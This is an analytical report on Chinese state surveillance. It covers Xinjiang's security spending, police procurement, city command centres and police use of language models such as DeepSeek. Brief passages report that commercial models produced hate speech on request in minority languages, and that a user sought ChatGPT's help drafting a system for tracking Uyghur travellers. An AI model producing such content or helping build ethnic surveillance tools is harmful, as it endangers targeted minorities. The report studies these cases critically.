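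The government publishes no full count of surveillance cameras. The Xinjiang Documentation Project cites an estimate that China had about 416 million in May 2021, or 54 per cent of the world's 770 million. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for ASPI, mentions an estimate of 600 million for Skynet alone. Others put the total at about 700 million, or one camera for every two people. Yet in 2017 a magazine of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, boasted of only 20 million. The larger totals probably include many cameras in shops, offices and blocks of flats that the police do not watch, though they can ask for footage after a crime.

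### City command centres

Many of these cameras feed into city command centres, often called "city brains", which combine video with emergency calls and sensor readings. Pudong, a district of Shanghai, opened one in 2018 that reportedly drew on at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. The centre's staff follow 150 indicators, including emergency calls, the number of visitors in parks and violations of rubbish rules. Towns and neighbourhoods in the district run smaller versions that report to it.

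One of these towns, Zhangjiang, sought software in 2023 to analyse 2,300 video feeds, and the technology company Baidu won the contract. The software had to spot illegally parked cars and street vendors, and raise an alarm when a crowd gathered, though officials did not specify which crowds mattered. They wrote that the system would "completely overturn the previous model of manual monitoring" and enforce some rules automatically, which Ryan and colleagues think may mean sending electronic fines.

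Illegal parking is one of the few offences that software can detect, judge and punish. A camera detects the car, a fixed rule makes it an offence, and a fine goes to the registered owner. Software can also detect a crowd, but officers must still decide whether it is a threat and go there to break it up. A police newspaper reported in 2020 that Hangzhou's city brain had matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. The newspaper had reason to choose a success, and one arrest does not show how often such alerts are wrong.

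### Procurement in four frontier regions

In *Monitoring the Frontier*, published by the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS) in September 2026, Kondi (2026) looked for similar purchases in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. According to Introvigne (2026), in *The Paper Trail of Repression*, C4ADS searched the records for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition", "biometrics" and "big data". It flagged only records that contained at least two of the terms, because a single term could appear in a tender for something harmless, such as school computers.

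Tatlow and Feng give the number of records for each region, counting the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps separately.

| Region | Records searched | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | 165,940 | December 2013 to January 2026 |
| Xinjiang | 112,077 | September 2020 to April 2025 |
| Tibet | 41,729 | July 2019 to June 2025 |
| Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps | 21,572 | June 2022 to April 2025 |
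| Hong Kong | 5,880 | December 2019 to April 2025 |

These are all the records C4ADS searched, and only a small fraction concern surveillance. In Xinjiang it flagged 368 contracts, fewer than one in 300.

Kondi's first main finding is that the police are the main buyers of surveillance equipment. In Xinjiang, however, police bureaus are listed as the buyer in only 55 of the flagged contracts, or 15 per cent, though they may still be the largest single group of buyers there. The second finding is that the police are acquiring biometric systems that use AI. For example, the Hong Kong police paid a subsidiary of the French company Thales more than 10 million US dollars in 2021 and 2023 for systems that identify palm prints and fingerprints.

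Kondi also found that most projects rely on Chinese distributors, especially the three largest telecommunications companies. China Mobile's Xinjiang branch had ten of the flagged contracts there, second only to a local technology company with 14. *Digital Surveillance in Tibet* (Namgyal, 2026), a study of China Mobile and China Telecom, likewise describes a closely integrated surveillance system in Tibet and neighbouring areas. Kondi's fourth finding is that Hikvision and Uniview, two Chinese manufacturers under American sanctions, remain major suppliers of the equipment. The sanctions do little to stop Chinese police bureaus from buying the two companies' cameras through Chinese distributors.

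Kondi describes Tibet as the prototype for this kind of surveillance and Xinjiang as where the government scaled it up. He argues that the tools then spread to Hong Kong and Inner Mongolia. Inner Mongolia is the more surprising of the two, because Mongols are not among the "Five Poisons", the groups the Party regards as the gravest threats to its rule.

The study is good evidence that all four regions buy the same kinds of equipment, but weaker evidence that the others copied Xinjiang. It includes no ordinary Han province for comparison, and such provinces buy similar equipment. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* describes a tender from Liaoning, in the northeast, for a camera that could track pedestrians and vehicles at the same time and link faces to bodies and number plates. In addition, the Xinjiang records begin in September 2020, after the campaign's peak, so they cannot show whether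 Xinjiang bought a tool before the other regions did.

C4ADS warns that the most sensitive contracts may never appear on public websites, and calls comparisons between regions "indicative rather than definitive". Orders for cameras also do not show that a region has adopted the more labour-intensive parts of Xinjiang's system, such as street-corner police stations, home stays and camps.

### Watching the people on the list

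In Xinjiang, the IJOP could prompt police to visit almost anyone at home because of an electricity bill. Elsewhere in China, cameras record everyone, but the police concentrate on "key persons", people they have registered as likely sources of crime or unrest. The C4ADS search included the phrase "11 types and 59 kinds of key persons".

The police can follow a listed person in great detail. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC) describes the file of one woman whom cameras had recorded 78 times at a single intersection. The file listed when she entered and left supermarkets and underground stations, and included diagrams of her relationships. Some of the data came from private cameras, including one at a ski lift. HRIC (2026) reports that such profiles estimate people's "political risk" before they have done anything in public, the same kind of preventive repression that the authorities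 in Xinjiang applied to millions.

Profiling software is cheap, probably because the police already have most of the data. In 2025 the police in Putuo, a district of Shanghai, sought a "holistic personnel profile system" for about 1.45 million yuan (200,000 US dollars), according to Chinascope's summary of a Deutsche Welle report from May 2026. In 2022 the counterterrorism police in Hangzhou offered about 85,000 dollars for a system to "predict and control" people with supposed links to terrorism before the Asian Games. IPVM's *Uyghur Students Targeted In PRC Police "Anti-Terrorism" Project* describes the tender, for which four companies competed.

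Police outside Xinjiang have also used general surveillance to search for particular groups. In Sanmenxia, a city in Henan, they ran more than 500,000 face recognition checks in one month to see whether people were Uyghur.

Provinces can share a list more easily than they can merge whole databases. During the pandemic, the red health codes of the Henan bank depositors also took effect in other provinces. According to Chinascope, the police now get an automatic alert when certain foreign correspondents enter their area. They can also predict a journalist's route from payments and ticket purchases, and pressure people before the journalist interviews them.

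A list is of little use against people who are not on it, such as most of the students who held up blank paper in 2022. To find such people in advance, the police would have to read and interpret what far more people say and do, which language models might make affordable.

### Language models for police and prosecutors

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that anyone could download and run on their own computers. The next month, Hangzhou announced that its city brain was using R1 to help process data. Many police bureaus made similar announcements that year, citing uses such as assessing risks, dispatching officers and analysing data. The police in Weiyuan, a county in the northwestern province of Gansu, gave more detail than most, saying their system combined video and sensor data and could "analyse suspect trajectories and vehicle characteristics".

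R1 handles only text, so other software must first turn the video into written records, such as a number plate with a time and place. The model can then search those records in response to a question in plain language, or summarise them for an officer. This would help a police bureau with too many recordings to watch. But cities announced these systems only weeks after the model came out, which left little time to test them.

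Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and suppliers have a motive to exaggerate, and that some of the capabilities may be "marketing and propaganda". In late 2025, they judged that city brains were at a fairly early stage of using generative AI. Models have improved a great deal since, so that judgment may be out of date. But none of the police announcements they cite includes results that outsiders could check.

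Prosecutors have gone further, using systems that also recommend decisions. Shanghai launched a case-handling system in 2019 that brings together evidence from the police, prosecutors and courts. Two academics who got access to it found that it used more than 50 factors to advise on arrest or bail, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system had recommended, but not how it worked or how accurate it was.

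In 2023 Shanghai's prosecutors began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents, and in March 2025 they added DeepSeek. The system now reviews evidence and recommends sentences. If it recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, or it recommends prosecution and the prosecutor wants to drop the case, the prosecutor has to explain why and submit a form for approval. In both examples, the extra work falls on a prosecutor who wants to be more lenient than the model. Agreeing with the software is also easier under the IJOP, though police in Xinjiang faced much greater danger if they overruled it.

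The prison authorities in Fujian, on the southeast coast, reported in March 2025 that they were using DeepSeek to link prisoners' family backgrounds, communications and risk assessments, and to predict their behavior. Zhang (2026) reports in *How Chinese police infiltrated and monitored the dark web* that researchers with links to law enforcement had built AI tools to classify illegal material on hidden websites.

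*The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Albee Zhang, 2026) describes a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026, where exhibitors showed cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". A fast pulse may show that someone is frightened, but innocent people are frightened of the police too. The exhibitors were selling a way to tell whether a person is loyal, which Xinjiang's camp officials never found.

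### Models that understand Uyghur

The Xinjiang police could not understand much of what they collected without Uyghur speakers, whom the government often distrusted. The phone-search app Clean Net Guard could find only exact copies of known files. A model that understood spoken Uyghur could recognise a new sermon, or a private joke about an official, without a Uyghur employee having to listen.

Ryan and colleagues found that Chinese authorities are developing tools to monitor opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, across text, audio and video, and are already testing some of these tools. DeepSeek and most other commercial models did not handle the languages well enough for this monitoring. Companies have little reason to spend heavily on languages with few speakers, so the state is funding the development.

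Demand for such tools has grown since July 2026, when a new law on "ethnic unity" came into force. Among many other duties, it requires local governments to improve early warning of ethnic tensions. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that only AI could provide enough labour to enforce such a broad law, but that it is not yet good enough. In their tests, commercial models still wrote hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian. They believe that the state has made progress in building minority-language data, but that this has not improved the models people use.

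These tests show that the models' safety filters work poorly in minority languages. They are weaker evidence about what the police can do, because a model that writes hate speech in Kazakh evidently has some command of the language, and the police may have better models.

### A proposal to track Uyghur travellers

In October 2025 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, reported that it had banned a user who was probably connected to a Chinese government body. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) says the user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn officials when people the police classed as high-risk and "Uyghur-related" were on their way. The proposal did not define "high-risk".

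The user did not ask ChatGPT to build the system, and OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built or used it. An ordinary database can compare bookings with a list of names without a language model. The case is evidence of what at least one official or contractor wanted, and that a language model is useful for paperwork. A second user wanted help with plans and advertising for a tool to scan foreign social media for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. OpenAI found no sign that this user had run the monitoring through ChatGPT.

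OpenAI has an interest in publicising such cases, because it presents its products to the US government as a democratic alternative to Chinese AI. But it acknowledged that the activity appeared to come from individual users rather than from institutions adopting its models.

### City agents, robots and drones

An AI agent can carry out a series of tasks instead of just answering a question. Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, sells agents to city governments. Its systems in Wuyishan, a tourist city in Fujian, and Yichang, a city on the Yangtze, handled local administration and social services. TMTPost's *AI Agents Will Serve People, Not Devices, Says Lenovo Group CEO* described them as pilots in 2025. TMTPost's *Lenovo Bets Big on 'Super Intelligent Agents'* lists transport, health care, energy and tourism among the fields the company was developing agents for, but does not list policing.

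By November 2026 Lenovo was introducing the agents in more than ten cities. That month it launched one in Dunhuang, an oasis town in Gansu known for its Buddhist caves. The launch report on the Phoenix news site, *联想IDC联合发布《城市超级智能体白皮书》* (2026), mostly describes personalised tours and souvenirs, although the system also covers protecting relics and city administration. Lenovo wants one system to manage both the city and the drones above it. A city that can coordinate tour buses, cameras and drones could in principle use the same software to respond to a protest, but there is no evidence that Lenovo's customers have done so.

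Some Chinese police already use robots. *AI-empowered safety* (Ji, 2026), an article in the state-run Beijing Review, describes a police unit in Wuxi, near Shanghai, that has more than 20 specialised robot dogs, as well as traffic robots and delivery vehicles. The traffic robots tell riders to put on helmets, and the dogs carry supplies, guide crowds and help dispose of explosives. Shenzhen, in the south, also had a traffic robot on duty in August 2026. The Wuxi police plan to let robots patrol housing compounds on their own. When a robot finds something wrong, it reports to a command centre, where officers decide what to do. A loudspeaker can be used to order someone to stop, but none of the tasks Ji describes involves arresting people.

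### Whether any of it has saved staff

Many of these systems are still pilots or proposals. Of those in use, few come with any figures on labour.

| System | Stage | Evidence of savings |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's video software in Zhangjiang | Contract awarded after a 2023 tender | A plan to end manual monitoring, but no results |
| DeepSeek in Hangzhou and Weiyuan | Announced in February 2025 | None |
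| Language models for Shanghai prosecutors | In use | None |
| Case-handling system for Anhui prosecutors | In use since April 2025 | Reported 50 to 70 per cent cut in review time |
| Monitoring in minority languages | In development, some of it on trial | None |
| Warning system for Uyghur travellers | Proposal only | None |
| Lenovo agents in Yichang and Wuyishan | Pilots in 2025 | General claims of efficiency |
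| Lenovo agent in Dunhuang | Launched in November 2026 | A forecast for cities in general |
| Police robots in Wuxi | In use, with independent patrols planned | None |
| Police drones near Yichang | In use by 2024 | Police claim of nearly 60 per cent better efficiency |

The figure from Anhui, an eastern province, is the most specific. It covers theft, assault, traffic accidents and dangerous driving, which are common offences and often simple to prove, and it measures only the time prosecutors spend reviewing a case. If review took 40 per cent of the time they spend on a case, cutting it by 60 per cent would save 24 per cent of the total. Prosecutors could use that time to handle more cases, and there is no report that Anhui has reduced the number of prosecutors.

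The drone figure is less convincing. Hubei Daily (2024) describes a minor collision in Dangyang, a small city near Yichang. Within ten minutes of the call, police had used a drone to photograph the cars and tell the drivers to go to a police office. This saved officers a journey, but they still had to deal with the drivers at the office. The police also said a drone could cover more than 10 kilometres in two or three minutes. It would have to fly at 200 kilometres an hour or more, far faster than ordinary police drones, so their claim about efficiency may be just as inexact.

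Yichang also uses more than 100 AI devices along its 232 kilometres of the Yangtze to detect illegal fishing and alert fisheries officers within seconds. Officials say human patrols could never have covered the whole river, so the devices mainly allowed the city to watch places it had not watched before. This may well increase the demand for officers, because each alert is a reason to send someone.

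Much of the other evidence describes what people hope or expect AI will do. The market research company IDC forecast in November 2026 that 70 per cent of Chinese cities would use AI agents by 2027, and that this would reduce the need for staff. Officials in Xiamen, on the southeast coast, drew up a list of AI projects they wanted, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, has translated. They expected software to make assessing the credit of people and companies more accurate and convenient. Ji calls AI a main driver of China's growing safety and notes that criminal cases fell by 12.8 per cent in 2025, but the article does not compare places that used AI with places that did not.

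Automation has probably gone furthest in online censorship. Software scans huge amounts of material and removes forbidden posts within seconds. Yet Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job adverts for censors in 2025 and found that companies were still hiring people to make the cultural and political judgments that the software could not. They expect better models to do more of this work. A censor's decision is much easier to automate than a police officer's, because no one has to go to the author's home to delete a post.

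## What the campaign cost in money and people

Chinese cities have published little evidence that software saves them staff, so Xinjiang's spending is still the best guide to what near-total control costs. In 2017 the region's public security expenditure, which pays for police, courts and prisons, reached 57.6 billion yuan, or about 8.5 billion US dollars. Spending at the same rate per inhabitant across China would have cost some 3.4 trillion yuan, about 4 per cent of the country's GDP that year. A determined government could probably have found the money, but it would have had far more trouble recruiting enough staff.

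### Spending from 2007 to 2024

| Year | Xinjiang's public security expenditure (billion yuan) | Share of the 2017 peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5.4 | 9% |
| 2016 | 30.1 | 52% |
| 2017 | 57.6 | 100% |
| 2023 | 54.4 | 94% |
| 2024 | 51.6 | 90% |

Most of these figures come from China's Ministry of Finance through CEIC's commercial data series *China Local Government*. The 2016 figure comes from Zenz's *China's Domestic Security Spending* (China Brief, 2018), which also gives the region's own first figure for 2017, a slightly higher 57.95 billion.

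Public security spending across all of China's provinces roughly tripled between 2007 and 2016, while in Xinjiang it grew five and a half times. Xinjiang's spending then almost doubled in Chen Quanguo's first full year. Some of the earlier growth may have been catching up, a possibility Zenz considered because western China's security apparatus was under-resourced in the early 2000s, but that does not explain the level spending reached. Before 2009 Xinjiang already spent slightly more per person than the average province. In 2017 it spent 2,417 yuan per person, more than three times the average of 763.

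Tibet spent more on security than Xinjiang, an estimated 3,137 yuan per inhabitant. The United States spent the equivalent of about 3,220 yuan, but wages and equipment prices are much lower in China. After adjusting for prices, China Brief puts Xinjiang's spending per inhabitant 32 per cent above that of the United States, but warns that such conversions were not designed for security spending.

By 2024 Xinjiang's public security spending had fallen only 10 per cent from its peak. Prices in China rose by roughly a tenth over those years, so the real fall was nearer a fifth. Some of the fall may be due to accounting, because in 2018 the government moved firefighters to a new emergency ministry outside this budget category. Xinjiang still spent about as much on public security in 2024 as on health, which had a budget of 51.9 billion yuan.

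Total spending does not show whether the assistant police Chen hired are still employed. Zenz and Leibold's estimates imply about 73,000 recruits in his first year. At the advertised average of 56,400 yuan a year, their wages would have come to 4.1 billion yuan. Spending fell by 6 billion yuan between 2017 and 2024, more than those wages, so the government could have dismissed all of them.

### A year of building

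Wages explain little of the 2017 jump in security spending. In *Xinjiang’s Re-Education and Securitization Campaign* (China Brief, 2018), Zenz examined budgets for the region, its prefectures and a sample of counties. He found that spending on five items together rose by nearly 20 billion yuan, or 213 per cent, in one year. The items were "social stability management", detention centres, the justice system, and two catch-all items, one for other policing and one for other security costs.

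In ten counties with large Muslim populations, these five items accounted for 98.9 per cent of all spending on security-related construction. The 213 per cent rise includes running costs as well as construction, because the same items covered both. But the two catch-all items grew the most, and about 70 per cent of their spending in the sampled counties went on building and other capital costs. Construction spending must therefore have risen very steeply, though the exact rate is unknown.

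Spending rose most in counties with large Muslim populations. In sampled counties where Muslims made up at least 35 per cent of the population, spending on the five items rose by 334 per cent, compared with 29 per cent in the others. Spending on detention centres quadrupled in counties with large minority populations. Across the region, spending on prisons doubled while spending on courts fell, which suggests that the extra prisoners were not getting ordinary trials.

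These budgets are also evidence against the official description of the camps as vocational schools. Xinjiang spent less on vocational education in 2017 than in 2016. In nine of the ten counties, vocational education received 106.8 million yuan, only 4.7 million of it for construction.

Most of the campaign's cost stayed in Xinjiang's budget, although the cost of a building programme should disappear once the building ends. Either the authorities kept building, as satellite images of growing detention sites suggest, or the cost of running what they had built replaced the cost of construction.

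### Costs outside the security budget

Public security spending excludes much of what the campaign used. The officials who stayed with Muslim families drew their salaries from the department, school or state company that employed them. Their visits took the equivalent of about 132,000 full-time posts in 2018. At 5,386 yuan a month, the average wage in Xinjiang's public institutions and larger companies, that work comes to 8.5 billion yuan a year, or about a seventh of the 2017 security budget.

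Some money for camps came from other budgets. Ruoqiang, a county in the south-east of the region, spent 6 million yuan from its fund for "urban and rural community affairs" on building re-education facilities, and later removed the figures from its website. Some spending on surveillance technology and urban management was also listed under other headings. The regional figure omits Beijing's direct spending, including much of the cost of the People's Armed Police, and the guards and scanners that shops had to pay for.

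Outsiders can check less of this than they could in 2018. The Xinjiang Public Security Department, the regional police headquarters, published accounts of 1.58 billion yuan for 2025 in its *新疆维吾尔自治区公安厅2025年度部门决算公开说明*, but withheld any description of its functions or structure. In any case, prefectures and counties did about 83 per cent of the spending.

### Who paid

Xinjiang could not have afforded the campaign alone. The region's budget report, Xinjiang Department of Finance's *关于2025年自治区预算执行情况和2026年自治区预算草案的报告* (2026), puts total government spending in 2025 at 661.8 billion yuan. The region raised 266.3 billion itself, and Beijing sent 398.5 billion, equal to about 60 per cent of the spending. If central money covers the same share of security spending, Beijing now pays roughly 30 billion yuan a year towards security in Xinjiang.

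Very little of this money is labelled as security spending. According to the Xinjiang Department of Finance's *关于2026年自治区转移支付预算情况的说明* (2026), Beijing promised Xinjiang 341.1 billion yuan in advance for 2026 and set aside only 3.9 billion of it for public security. Most of the rest is general support or money for areas such as schools, pensions and farming. General support still helps pay for police, because a county that gets money for teachers can spend more of its own on guards.

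Xinjiang has become less dependent on Beijing for money. Its own revenue covered 27 per cent of its spending in 2020 and 40 per cent in 2025. The finance department attributes the growth in revenue to social stability, which may be partly true. But nearly a third of the region's revenue in 2025 came from a tax on natural resources and from fees and sales involving state-owned resources and assets, and Xinjiang would have had its coal and oil without the security campaign.

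The department also warns that it will be hard to keep raising the growth rate of central transfers, and that "social stability" is among the areas that will need more money. Final accounts in the Xinjiang Department of Finance's *关于2025年自治区本级决算（草案）的报告* (2026) show that these transfers fell by 0.7 per cent in 2025, though mostly because Beijing moved some bond money to another budget.

Nineteen other provinces and cities also gave Xinjiang 19.7 billion yuan in 2025 under a scheme called "pairing assistance", according to Xinhua's *19 Chinese provinces, municipalities allocate 19.7b yuan in 2025* (2026). The money is for development and public services, not policing. All this support is possible because Xinjiang has less than 2 per cent of China's people. If every province had a security system like Xinjiang's, none would have money to spare for the others.

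### Closed shops and missing workers

The campaign also harmed the economy, though it is hard to say by how much. In a 2017 China Brief article, Zenz and Leibold describe officials in Urumqi systematically shutting Uyghur migrants' shops. A local businessman told them that security measures had bankrupted many companies, even in the richer north. Shops had to install alarms and riot-proof doors, and the authorities rationed sugar to prevent people from using it in bombs. Projects that other provinces had paid for lacked customers.

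According to official statistics, private investment in buildings, machinery and other fixed assets fell by 22 per cent in 2016, or nearly 100 billion yuan, after years of rapid growth. Investment in housing fell by 15 per cent in Urumqi and 22 per cent in Karamay, both mainly Han cities. If the campaign caused the whole fall in private investment, the lost investment would be a far larger cost than the security budget.

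But Chen took office two-thirds of the way through the year. If investors had kept spending at their usual, steady rate until he arrived, they would have had to cut spending by about two-thirds in the last four months to bring the annual total down by 22 per cent. The slowdown had also begun earlier. Output per person fell by 1.4 per cent in 2015, and manufacturing, mining, construction and transport lost jobs in 2014 and 2015. Karamay is an oil town, and oil prices had collapsed in 2014.

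Zenz and Leibold also attribute the earlier job losses to security. They could be partly right, since Zhang Chunxian's "people's war on terror" began in 2014, but the losses would then be a cost of the longer crackdown rather than of Chen's campaign. The clearest costs of Chen's campaign follow directly from its rules, which, for example, sent Uyghur workers back to villages with few jobs.

Detention removed many more people from work. If the million detainees would each have earned as much as workers in Xinjiang's small private businesses, about 37,600 yuan a year, the region lost 38 billion yuan in wages for every year they were detained. Many were farmers who earned much less. Using the average income per person in Kashgar prefecture, an average that includes children and old people, the loss would be 11 billion yuan a year. Neither figure includes what families lost when nobody was left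 to harvest a crop or run a shop. Some detainees later worked in factories, which made up for part of the lost output, but they had not freely chosen that work.

Han residents disliked the controls as well. One man whose family had lived in the north for three generations said that even Han from areas with few Uyghurs were desperate to leave. Another source quoted a Han friend's joke that "the Uyghurs at last have a hero", because Chen was driving the Han away. These remarks don't establish how many Han left. China's 2020 census counted about two million more Han in Xinjiang than the 2010 census, so arrivals exceeded any departures over the decade as a whole.

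### Multiplying by China

China had about 1.39 billion people in 2017. The simplest calculation multiplies Xinjiang's public security expenditure per inhabitant by that number:

2,417 yuan × 1.39 billion = 3.36 trillion yuan.

China spent 1.24 trillion yuan on domestic security, or 1.5 per cent of GDP. Matching Xinjiang's spending of 2,417 yuan per person across the country would have cost another 2.1 trillion yuan, about twice China's defence spending. The true gap is a little wider, because the national total includes the central government's direct spending and Xinjiang's figure does not.

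This calculation spreads the cost over everyone in Xinjiang, although the campaign was aimed at about 13 million of them. Assigning all the spending to those 13 million gives a much higher figure:

57.95 billion yuan ÷ 13 million = 4,458 yuan per person;

4,458 yuan × 1.39 billion = 6.2 trillion yuan, or about 7.5 per cent of GDP.

That figure is too high, because Xinjiang's police and courts also handled ordinary crimes and cases. A fairer method treats the provincial average of 763 yuan per inhabitant as the cost of normal policing. The remaining 1,654 yuan for each of Xinjiang's 24 million inhabitants comes to 39.7 billion yuan, or about 3,050 yuan per person if divided among Turkic Muslims alone. Adding back the 763 yuan gives 3,814 yuan per person, which would come to 5.3 trillion yuan if applied to all of China.

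The same multiplication works for staff, but the populations they covered differ. The police served all of Xinjiang, while the visiting officials and the camps dealt almost entirely with Turkic Muslims.

| What China would need at Xinjiang's rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Police | 478 ÷ 100,000 × 1.39 billion | 6.6 million |
| Convenience police stations | 1.39 billion ÷ 3,200 | 430,000 |
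| Visiting officials | 1.1 million ÷ 13 million × 1.39 billion | 118 million |
| Places in camps and prisons | 1 million ÷ 13 million × 1.39 billion | 107 million |
| Guards for those places | 107 million × 0.08 | 8.6 million |

Zenz and Leibold estimated that China had 2.6 million police in 2017, so it would have needed 4 million more to reach the 6.6 million required to match Xinjiang's rate. At the lowest estimate of that rate, 330 per 100,000, the total would be 4.6 million. Either number would be too small to guard 107 million detainees, because the first row is based on the assumption that most inhabitants are not targets. If Xinjiang's whole force is assigned to the 13 million people targeted there, as in the spending calculation, the same ratio gives 12 million police for China.

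In a population of 1.4 billion, one visiting official for every 12 people would mean nearly 120 million officials. Each visited for only five days in every sixty, so about 10 million people living in other people's homes without a day off could do the same work. At 250 working days a year, it would take 14 million full-time posts.

These sums leave out some costs and overstate others. They exclude lost output, the costs that businesses bore and the visitors' salaries, which would add about 0.9 trillion yuan a year at Xinjiang's average wage. But 2017 was a year of heavy construction, and a national system could share software that each region would otherwise buy separately. Xinjiang is also thinly populated, so a police station in a coastal city would cover many more people. Differences in wages matter less. Rich provinces would have to pay more than Xinjiang and poor ones less, but Zenz's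 price adjustments put Xinjiang's average wage within about 1 per cent of the national average.

### At today's budgets

Xinjiang's public security spending in 2024 was just under 2,000 yuan for each of its 26 million inhabitants. Spending at that rate for all 1.41 billion people in China would cost 2.8 trillion yuan, or about 2 per cent of GDP. That is nearly twice the 1.44 trillion yuan the country spent on public security in 2022. If all of Xinjiang's spending is assigned to the 13 million, the rate per person doubles and the national cost rises to 5.6 trillion yuan.

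The 2024 budget, however, covers a system that the government had already built, with fewer checkpoints on the streets. A national campaign as intense as Xinjiang's in 2017 would have to build that system first. At 4 per cent of GDP, it would have cost about 5.6 trillion yuan in 2025. The Chinese Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) puts government spending under the general budget that year at 28.7 trillion, so security would have taken almost a fifth of it. That is nearly as much as the entire deficit, which was 5.66 trillion.

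The government would start from a weak financial position. Its general revenue fell by 1.7 per cent in 2025, and local governments, which pay for most policing, also earned less from selling land. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, concludes in *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* (2026) that the finances are more strained than they look, and it doubts that large spending increases are feasible. Leaders who believed their rule was in danger might still cut other spending, raise taxes or borrow. The cost would be very painful, but states have paid as much for wars.

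### Which resource runs short first

Machines would be the easiest part of extending the campaign to the whole country. At the prices Shawan county paid, enough iris scanners, fingerprint machines and face-image devices would cost about 18 billion yuan. A nationwide version of Shawan's camera system would cost 730 billion yuan to build and 123 billion a year to maintain, still less than the annual wages of the visiting officials.

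If China extended the campaign to the whole country, it would run short of officials first. Xinjiang used 1.1 million, nearly its entire civil service, for 24 million inhabitants. At the same ratio, China would have 64 million officials, little more than half the number it needed, because officials in Xinjiang visited only about half the population. To cover everyone, each official would have to increase their time in other people's homes from thirty days a year to sixty, almost a quarter of their working time. The officials' own families would also need visits.

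The government could instead hire 14 million full-time visitors, along with 4 million police and the camp guards. China has well over 700 million workers, so it has enough people. But Xinjiang struggled to fill its police jobs even though it offered good wages in a poor region. It also relied on Han officials to watch Turkic Muslims and borrowed prison staff from the rest of the country. A campaign against the whole population would have to recruit nearly all its watchers from the people it suspected.

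## Whether the campaign achieved its aims

Xinjiang has had no known major attack since Chen Quanguo arrived in August 2016, and no known protest movement among its Turkic Muslims. If the aim was obedience, the campaign largely succeeded. It is harder to say how much of the calm the campaign caused, because violence may already have been falling. There is also little sign that the campaign changed what adults believe. Its most lasting effects may be on the next generation, which is smaller and is taught in Chinese.

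### What Beijing wanted

The official goal of "social stability and lasting peace and security" could cover at least four aims: ending attacks, preventing organised opposition, changing what Turkic Muslims believed and how they saw themselves, and securing a border region that matters for trade and energy. Quiet streets are evidence about attacks and opposition, but not about beliefs. China's State Council Information Office sets a demanding standard for beliefs. It writes that "without the people's support, all efforts are futile", and it wants believers to identify more closely with China, its culture and the Communist Party.

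Researchers disagree about why the government turned to mass detention in 2017. Most explanations cited domestic causes, whether unrest, a harder line on minorities, or Chen himself. In *Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression* (International Security, winter 2019/20), Sheena Greitens, Myunghee Lee and Emir Yazici added a foreign cause. They argue that between 2014 and 2016 China's leaders came to see Uyghur links with militants in Southeast Asia and the Middle East as a real risk rather than a theoretical one. The day after Chen's appointment, for example, a suicide bomber attacked the Chinese embassy in Kyrgyzstan, and the Kyrgyz authorities blamed Uyghur militants with ties to Syria.

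The leaders also decided that China's Muslims were easier to recruit than they had thought. On this account, they tried to inoculate a whole population against recruitment, which would explain why officials detained people collectively, indoctrinated them and put pressure on Uyghurs abroad. The reasons officials recorded for detentions fit this account, since many concerned calls, travel or relatives abroad. Chen's personal methods explain less, because he had policed Tibet heavily without building camps on this scale. However, Human Rights Watch reported in 2012 that the authorities there had sent hundreds of Tibetans for re-education after they returned from religious teachings in India.

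One objection is that Chinese leaders had an incentive to blame foreign terrorists whatever they believed. In *The War on the Uyghurs* (2020), the anthropologist Sean Roberts argues that the militant threat was very small and that Beijing used it to justify a longer project of settlement and assimilation. The leaked closed-door speeches, which persuaded Zenz that the fear was partly sincere, weaken the claim that it was only a pretext.

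The campaign's breadth is a bigger problem for the theory. Fear of fighters in Syria does not explain why officials interned people for having too many children, or why schools stopped teaching in Uyghur. The theory better explains the timing and the focus on travellers. Greitens and her colleagues offer it as an addition to the domestic explanations.

### The record of attacks

These are the best-known incidents in Xinjiang, or linked to it, from the Urumqi riots onwards.

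| Date | Place | Event | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | Urumqi | Riots | 197 |
| October 2013 | Beijing | Car attack | 5, including 3 attackers |
| March 2014 | Kunming | Stabbings at a railway station | 31 victims |
| May 2014 | Urumqi | Market bombing | 43 |
| July 2014 | Yarkand county | Attacks and police shootings | 96 by the official count |
| September 2014 | Luntai county | Bombings | 50 by the official count, including attackers |
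| September 2015 | Aksu prefecture | Attack at a coal mine | 16 by the official count, about 50 according to Radio Free Asia |
| December 2016 | Karakax county | Vehicle and bomb attack on a Party office | At least 1 victim |
| February 2017 | Pishan county | Stabbings | 5 victims and 3 attackers |

In September 2017 China Brief described the attacks after the one at the coal mine as comparatively minor and apparently unpremeditated stabbings. They were smaller, but the attackers in Karakax had brought a bomb. The State Council Information Office now writes that violent and terrorist events "have not happened for many years". Chinese officials have usually dated the last one to December 2016, which leaves out the Pishan stabbings that Chinese media reported two months later.

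Outsiders cannot check the claim fully. The government took about two months to acknowledge the coal mine attack, and the world learned of it sooner only because Radio Free Asia's reporters telephoned people in the area. Such calls became far more dangerous once officials began interning people for contact with foreigners. Zenz and Leibold judged in 2017 that a major incident was unlikely to go completely unnoticed. That judgment is reasonable for a bombing in a city, but the killing of a village official could well stay secret.

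The violence also seems to have eased before Chen arrived. In the two years to September 2015 there were at least five attacks that each killed about 30 people or more, if Radio Free Asia's death count for the mine attack is right. In the next eleven months there were none. This is weak evidence of a decline, because if such attacks came at random, at an average of two and a half a year, eleven months without one would occur about 10 per cent of the time. Ten years without one would be practically impossible at that rate, so something did reduce the violence.

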